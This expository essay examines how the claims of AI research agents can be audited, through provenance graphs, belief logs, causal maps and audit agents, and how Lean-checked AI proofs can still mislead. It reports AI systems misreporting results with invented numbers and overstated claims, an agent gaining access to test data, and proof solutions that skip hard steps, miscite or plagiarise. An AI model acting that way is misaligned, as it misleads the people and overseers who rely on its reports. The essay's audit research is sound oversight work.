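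The best system's answers would also take the longest to check. GPT-5 Deep Research wrote about 142 statements per answer, with an average of 1.4 citations each, or roughly 200 citations in total. At two minutes per citation, a reader would need nearly seven hours to check one answer.

### An experiment that missed its goal

Agents that run experiments can misreport both their own results and other people's. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI released in 2024. They ran it on a GPT-4o model from May 2024, so their results describe an older system. They asked it to find ways to save energy in recommender systems, programs that predict what a user will like.

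Five of The AI Scientist's 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. It wrote papers about the other seven, at about $6 each, and four of the papers contained wrong or invented numbers. In one paper, it wrote that it had developed an energy-efficient algorithm. The evidence was more accurate predictions and a training time of 115 seconds instead of 116, but memory use had increased. The paper did not discuss the extra memory or whether the one-second difference was meaningful.

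Another experiment was meant to test a setting at 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the code kept it at 2. The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed the most serious errors.

A record linking each claim to the goal and the result would have made the energy claim easy to question, since better predictions are not evidence of lower energy use. But Rasheed and colleagues' own account of this case shows how easily a claim can differ from its source. They write that the algorithm needed 23% more computing operations and 18% more time. Neither figure is in the February 2025 version of the evaluation, which gives no count of operations and reports slightly faster training.

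They also say that the evaluators spent hours tracing the error, comparable to the time needed to do the research by hand. Beel and colleagues give no separate figure for this tracing, but report about ten hours for brainstorming, reviewing outputs and refining results in the whole project.

### Four measures and a worked example

Rasheed and colleagues want agents to build a graph of sources, reasoning steps and claims as they work. Each source comes with an excerpt, so that a reader can go straight to the passage. Arrows lead from sources through reasoning steps to claims, with labels such as "supports" or "contradicts". Each "supports" arrow also has a strength between 0 and 1. They define four measures on this graph:

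| Measure | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete trail to sources / all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim more strongly than a set threshold / all citations |
| Contradiction transparency | Contradictions between sources that the agent reports / all contradictions between its sources |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim |

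Take an invented report on the blood-pressure drug, with ten claims and 12 citations.

| Claims | Complete trail | Citations | Citations that support the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 6 | yes | 8 | 8 |
| 7 and 8 | yes | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | no | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | no | 0 | 0 |

Coverage is 8/10, or 0.80, and soundness is 9/12, or 0.75. Claims 7 and 8 show why the two can differ. Claim 7 is that the drug prevents strokes, but the trial it traces to measured only blood pressure. In claim 9, the agent combined two trials without recording how, and claim 10 has no source.

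If the sources contradict one another on four points, such as whether the drug causes dizziness, and the report mentions only one of these contradictions, its contradiction transparency is 0.25. If an expert checks five of the report's ten claims in 2, 3, 3, 5 and 12 minutes, the average audit effort is 5 minutes per claim, and checking all ten would take about 50 minutes.

The definitions have gaps. Soundness compares each source with the whole claim, so a claim that a drug works in both men and women, with one trial cited for each, would fail on both citations even though the two trials together support it. Contradiction transparency covers only sources that the agent retrieved, so an agent that never finds a contrary trial loses no points for omitting it.

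Rasheed and colleagues also depart from their own definitions in their only worked example. They list three claims but count four, and they count conflicts between a source and a claim as contradictions, although they defined contradictions as conflicts between sources. Two auditors could easily give the same report different scores, and nobody can set a pass mark until auditors can score reports consistently.

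### A log of changing beliefs

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built software that makes an agent record how each result affects its hypotheses. They were responding partly to the finding by Krishnan and Jablonka's team that agents often leave evidence unused. Under their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, the agent registers each hypothesis with a probability that it is true. When a relevant result comes in, the agent attaches it to the hypothesis, gives a new probability and explains the change. The software keeps every entry unchanged.

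It also lets the agent change the probability only by attaching evidence. If that evidence is a calculation or analysis, the agent must certify that the result is trustworthy. It lets the agent declare a hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and refuted only at 0.2 or less.

One hypothesis started at a probability of 0.35 and fell to 0.16 after a single piece of evidence, so the agent marked it as refuted. Its odds fell from 0.54 (0.35/0.65) to 0.19 (0.16/0.84), which is reasonable only if the evidence was about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. A reader can check whether the evidence was that strong and dispute the figure, which an ordinary log would not provide.

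The agents, running on GPT-5.5, had to work out which crystal structures a particular simulation method favours for a family of compounds, and why. A planning agent with the same model and computing tools spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on explicit changes of belief. With the protocol, 78% of the moves that followed new evidence were changes of belief. Much of this difference arises because only the agent using the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs. Takahara and Mizoguchi ran each condition three times and did not compare the quality of the two agents' conclusions.

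The logs contain real reversals. The agent's probability for one textbook explanation fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and its probability for a revised version of that explanation, which it wrote itself, fell from 0.58 to 0.18. But every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that warranted them, or may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured severely enough.

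A weaker model can also fail to follow the protocol. In one of three runs, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

### A map of supported steps

In *An Interaction Language Model*, Ganguly, Jiang and colleagues (2026) are stricter and accept only causal steps that their collection of papers supports. They built a map of 635 cause-and-effect links between phenomena in molecular diffusion, drawn from 145 papers, and stored supporting paragraphs for each link. The user names a cause and an effect. If the map contains a path between them, the software returns it. Otherwise, a small model proposes intermediate steps, and the software rejects any that are not on the map.

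When asked to connect a temperature gradient with mass transfer, the system produced two steps: the gradient drives diffusion, and diffusion drives mass transfer. It had 12 paragraphs of evidence for the first step and five for the second. Other accepted steps have only one supporting paragraph.

| Test | Interaction Language Model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave an acceptable chain (36 questions) | 94.4% | 91.7% |
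| Steps that match a link on the map | 100% | 0.7% |
| Refused when the map had no path (31 questions) | 83.9% | 0% |
| Responded correctly to unfamiliar terms (39 questions) | 43.6% | 84.6% |

The two systems differ by one question in the first row, so they were about equally correct. The second row is much less informative than it looks, because the 100% follows from the design and Claude's own names for phenomena rarely matched the map's vocabulary. In a sample of 15 of Claude's chains, 81% of the citation steps named real laws, textbooks or papers. Many of its steps may therefore have had support, but a reader would have to find and check that support without the map.

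Refusing to answer when the map has no path is useful if a scientist wants only documented mechanisms, but a mechanism may be possible even if its path is missing. Asked how a surface reaction leads to adsorption, Claude answered that the reaction uses up material at the surface, creating a concentration gradient that brings in more material to be adsorbed. Ganguly and colleagues count this as an error because it reverses the usual order, in which adsorption comes first. Claude's chain is still physically reasonable, and the map may lack the links for it, since it has only 635 links and will be missing many.

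### Whether the records are worth their cost

Keeping a graph takes extra computing, and checking claims during writing slows the agent down. Rasheed and colleagues reply that automated checks take milliseconds per claim and prevent errors that are hard to find later, but they did not measure this on a working agent. They add that better models won't remove the need to trace claims, because readers of a correct report still need to know which source supports each claim.

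*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that saves a record of every action, and a separate audit agent that answers scientists' questions about the records and reruns analyses. Scientists who worked with the audit agent found 14 times as many real errors as those who reviewed the work by hand. The audit agent also revealed that the research agent had gained access to test data while developing a model. The team restored an earlier state, blocked that access and repeated the affected work.

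The auditor had an F1 score of 96.5% on errors that the team had planted. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, but the comparison with manual review suggests that good records can save much of the work.

A harder problem is that a model usually writes the links too, and it can get them wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted the links on the diffusion map, and the agent in the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol certifies its own evidence. If a model also checks the links, its overall score can be nearly right even when many of its individual labels are wrong. Suppose that 75 of 100 citations are sound, and that an LLM judge wrongly rejects eight of them and wrongly accepts five of the other 25. Its soundness score is 0.72, close to the true 0.75, but 13 of its labels are wrong, so a reader can't use the score to tell whether a particular link is sound.

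The recorded reasoning steps have a similar weakness. Rasheed and colleagues complain that an LLM's real reasoning is lost with the computation that produced each token. A graph written by the same LLM gives readers a justification they can test, which is enough to judge the claim, but it does not recover the reasoning that led the model to make it.

Some links can be checked without relying on a model's opinion. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest replacing the agent's certification with checks by ordinary software where possible, or with an independent auditor. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes ReAgent, a system that compares agent-written papers with their code, partly by running the code. For claims about documents, the excerpt is the best safeguard, because a person can read it and disagree with the label.

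Even a perfect record can lead to a false conclusion, as when a report faithfully describes an invented disease. In the trial with the faulty monitors, the claim "The drug lowers systolic pressure by 9 mmHg" has a complete trail to a real paper that supports it, and no source contradicts it. An expert could confirm all this in two minutes. Rasheed and colleagues would not count an agent as auditable if reviewers had to repeat its experiments, but here only new measurements would expose the error. Once someone has made them, searching the graph for the trial would list every claim that relied on it, so the authors would know what to correct.

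## Mathematical proofs that a computer checks

A complete proof contains all the evidence for a mathematical claim, so the claim doesn't depend on measuring instruments. A formal proof is written in a language that lets a small program check each step. When an LLM writes such a proof, readers don't have to trust its prose. In autumn 2026, LLMs produced formal proofs for some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

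### How Lean checks a proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists several languages for formal proofs. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while he worked at Microsoft. The user writes both the statement and its proof in Lean. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's library defines n as even if some number k satisfies n = k + k. The proof then has four steps:

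1. Since m is even, take a number k with m = k + k.
2. Since n is even, take a number l with n = l + l.
3. Offer k + l as the number that makes m + n even.
4. Show that (k + k) + (l + l) = (k + l) + (k + l), using the rules that order and grouping don't matter in addition.

A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems or the rules of logic. If step 3 contained only k, the kernel would reject the proof, however convincing the explanation was. An LLM can therefore make a thousand failed attempts without harm. A proof can use any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, without proving them again.

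Lean allows an author to write "sorry" in place of a missing step, or to add new axioms, so someone has to check that a proof does neither. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) describes Comparator, a tool that checks that a proof establishes exactly a given formal statement and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, mentions a recent soundness bug, the kind that could make a kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Checking a proof with a second, independently written kernel reduces this risk.

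Formal proofs used to take people years to write. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and runs to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days, in 13 million lines. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the code. His own computer ran out of memory, so he could run the check only after the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

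In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied the proof. Still, anyone with the code and a large enough computer can repeat Lean's check, which isn't possible with a referee's opinion.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

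On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-generated mathematics, with results on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs.

One of the results was a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than a standard approximation method, unless P = NP. An example is Max Cut, the problem of splitting a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The standard method always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number of links, and the result implies that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more.

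The proof has a Lean certificate, but no human seemed to have understood it when it came out, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what one of the proof's central constructions achieves, and it had to combine claims from throughout the paper to answer. People also had to check whether the formal statement matched Khot's conjecture. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the collection matched the original problems.

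Another result concerns how many arithmetic operations it takes to multiply two matrices, which are n × n tables of numbers. The count grows as a power of n, and ω is the lowest exponent that methods can get arbitrarily close to. The schoolbook method has an exponent of 3. Decades of work had lowered the best known upper bound on ω to about 2.371, and many researchers expected ω to be 2. OpenAI's models proved that it is exactly 9/4. For n = 10,000, n³ is a trillion, n^(9/4) is a billion and n² is 100 million.

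The first part of the proof, from 2 October, gave 9/4 as an upper bound over the complex numbers. Rafael Pass then found an independent proof, and other mathematicians extended the bound to every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Shpilka (2026) explained the method for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The second part, a 111-page paper from 24 November, proved that no algorithm can do better.

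The formal theorem states that ω = 9/4 over every field, for algorithms that add, subtract and multiply. The paper's main theorem also allows division, and it includes a lower bound: multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million for n = 10,000. Maier read the formal statement and found that it covers neither division nor this bound. Leaving out division matters little for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite fields, algorithms can avoid division without increasing the exponent. Only the written proof supports the bound of n^(9/4)/2.

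OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions got the most thorough human review. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. The Lean proof covers pure Yang–Mills theory, without matter particles such as quarks. It doesn't prove the "mass gap", the other half of the Millennium Prize problem.

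A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the proof before its release. In early November they were checking whether the definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version agreed with the informal account. In their fourth statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they explain that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question for people, they write, is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

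Douglas and colleagues found the initial formal statement "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. An existence theorem is a statement that something with certain properties exists, and if it lists too few properties, something other than the intended object may have them all. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

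In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which has many consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take about 200 days, but a reader needs only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses to know what Lean has verified.

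### How a formal statement can go wrong

Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for them. The sentence "if a − b = 0 then a = b" is therefore true of integers but false of Lean's natural numbers, because 2 − 3 = 0 and 2 is not 3. Anyone who formalized the sentence with natural numbers instead of integers would soon notice, because no proof of it would pass.

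A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to show that 100n is at least n² for every natural number n. This is false for n = 101, where the two sides are 10,100 and 10,201. But if the formal statement is 100n − n² ≥ 0, Lean will accept a one-line proof, because no natural number is negative. The theorem is valid, but it does not establish which of 100n and n² is larger.

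Xena gives a similar example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A version stated for all of Lean's natural numbers looks right but is false, because those numbers include 0, and a, b and c can all be 0. An LLM asked to settle this version could refute it in one line, and Lean would accept the refutation. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results. Checking that the counterexample doesn't exploit a mistake in the formal statement is particularly important for such results.

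Sometimes the Lean code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper's title. According to Xena, 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

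A Lean expert can usually compare a short statement with its English version quickly, but the comparison takes much longer when mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those of the 26 exceptional groups.

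He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. If a mistaken definition had left one of these groups off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But if a definition were too broad and let in groups that don't belong, every finite simple group would still be on the list.

### Checked theorems and unchecked papers

Even when the formal statement is right, the proof in the paper may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to turn a faulty proof into Lean. The theorem was that

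p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). The faulty proof used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which equals −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. Astra returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, and it passed. Someone who knew only that the proof had been "checked in Lean" would have wrongly trusted the written version.

A model that translates a written proof into Lean revises its code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel never compares the code with the written proof. If a step in the written proof is wrong, the model can get its code accepted only by replacing that step.

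Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof from September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The proof shows that a solution can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. One lemma in the paper bounds a function N⁻¹F in terms of F:

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Here ‖F‖ᵣ is the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order r. The corresponding Lean theorem has m + 5 instead of m + 4, so it needs a bound on one more derivative and is a weaker result. The paper's proof sums terms that shrink like 1/|k|³ over a two-dimensional grid of points k, while the Lean proof uses terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires the extra derivative.

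The weaker bound was enough for the main theorem, which Lean has verified. But a mathematician who used the paper's lemma in another proof would be relying on a claim that Lean never checked, though Bastounis and colleagues don't say the lemma is false.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. The task is harder than deciding whether a given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no program can do in all cases. This result is about arbitrary texts, including ones whose meaning depends on unsolvable problems, and it doesn't prevent people from checking one particular statement, as the Yang–Mills committee did. Bastounis and colleagues want AI-written proofs on paper to go through the same peer review as any others, which is reasonable for any paper whose intermediate results people will use.

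### Informal proofs that experts read

Most mathematical proofs are still written in prose, and the First Proof project has tested how well AI systems write them. Its first round, *First Proof* (2026), published ten questions from the organizers' own research in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted. Anyone could try the questions, but there was no formal grading.

For the stricter second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten new problems whose solutions had never appeared online. They ran four systems themselves: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three scaffolds that academic teams had built around public models. The systems produced 39 solutions. Two or three specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it, and about 30 mathematicians took part.

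For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced an acceptable solution that needed minor revisions at most. For two others, the best attempt needed major repairs. No system made substantial progress on the last, a problem in metric geometry. One solution used a new approach that impressed the referees. The systems used models from May 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

The referees often found that a solution covered the routine parts in meticulous detail and passed over the hardest step. Some solutions gave "standard arguments" as the reason for a key claim, and some cited papers that did not contain the result. The detail in the easy parts could make the whole proof look careful to a hurried reader. Lean rules out both faults within a formal proof, because the author must supply every step and can cite a theorem only if the library contains it in exactly the form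 the proof needs.

OpenAI's release also suggests that formal checking is worthwhile. By November, the company had withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean proof. It would be hard for experts to review so many papers. With two referees each, the 722 papers would need 1,444 reports, and First Proof limited its solutions to 12 pages.

### Credit for earlier work

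The Yang–Mills committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work its construction relies on. Proof checkers such as Lean cannot detect this, because they verify only that each step follows from what came before. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, notes more generally that a checked proof does not establish novelty, significance or human contribution, which all need separate evidence.

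Informal proofs have the same problem. Richard Schwartz, who contributed one of First Proof's problems, had already published a similar theorem, and three systems solved the problem by adapting his earlier proof. Several solutions copied his terms, the letters he used as labels, and his phrasing, in places line by line, without citing the paper. Abouzaid and colleagues write that referees would have flagged this as plagiarism if a person had submitted it. The academic teams had tried to check citations with their scaffolds, but only someone who knew Schwartz's work could notice that a citation was missing.

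A theorem with missing credits can still be true, but it is harder to understand because the earlier papers often explain why a construction works. Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper mentioned earlier work without explaining why it could use that work despite known impossibility results, and that many citations were irrelevant. Friedman points out that OpenAI's papers name only the company as author, which is highly unusual in mathematics. Journals expect named people to answer for a paper, including its credits.

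The committee had withheld the proof while it examined whether the proof was correct and who should get credit, and some scientists objected. Douglas and colleagues concluded that a short, fixed delay is useful because the material can then be released with an explanation of what it establishes. They also decided that the physics community should set such a policy. Until it does, they will release new material immediately and mark it as unassessed.

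### Why most of science has no such checker

Lean can check a proof because mathematicians agree on the axioms and everything else follows by logic. An empirical claim also depends on premises about the world. In the blood-pressure trial, one could easily prove in Lean that if the recorded difference was 9 mmHg and the monitors were accurate, then the patients' pressure differed by 9 mmHg. The kernel would accept the proof even though the monitors were faulty.

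Most scientific conclusions are only probable, so even a flawless argument for one can end in a false statement. New evidence can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable when scientists drew it. A second trial may find no effect, or someone may discover that the groups in the first trial differed from the start. But new facts can never invalidate a theorem that has been formally proved from the axioms.

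Many scientific terms are also hard to define formally. To formalize "the drug is effective", someone would first have to specify the patients, the dose, the duration and the comparison. LLM summaries of medical papers tended to drop these details.

Computers can still check parts of empirical work. Lean can check the derivation of a formula, or a proof that a statistical program meets its specification. Researchers can also alter the data to test whether an agent's answer depends on them. But even in physics, a formal proof covers only the mathematics. If someone proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically, which is still an open problem, physicists would still need experiments to find out how well it describes the strong force.
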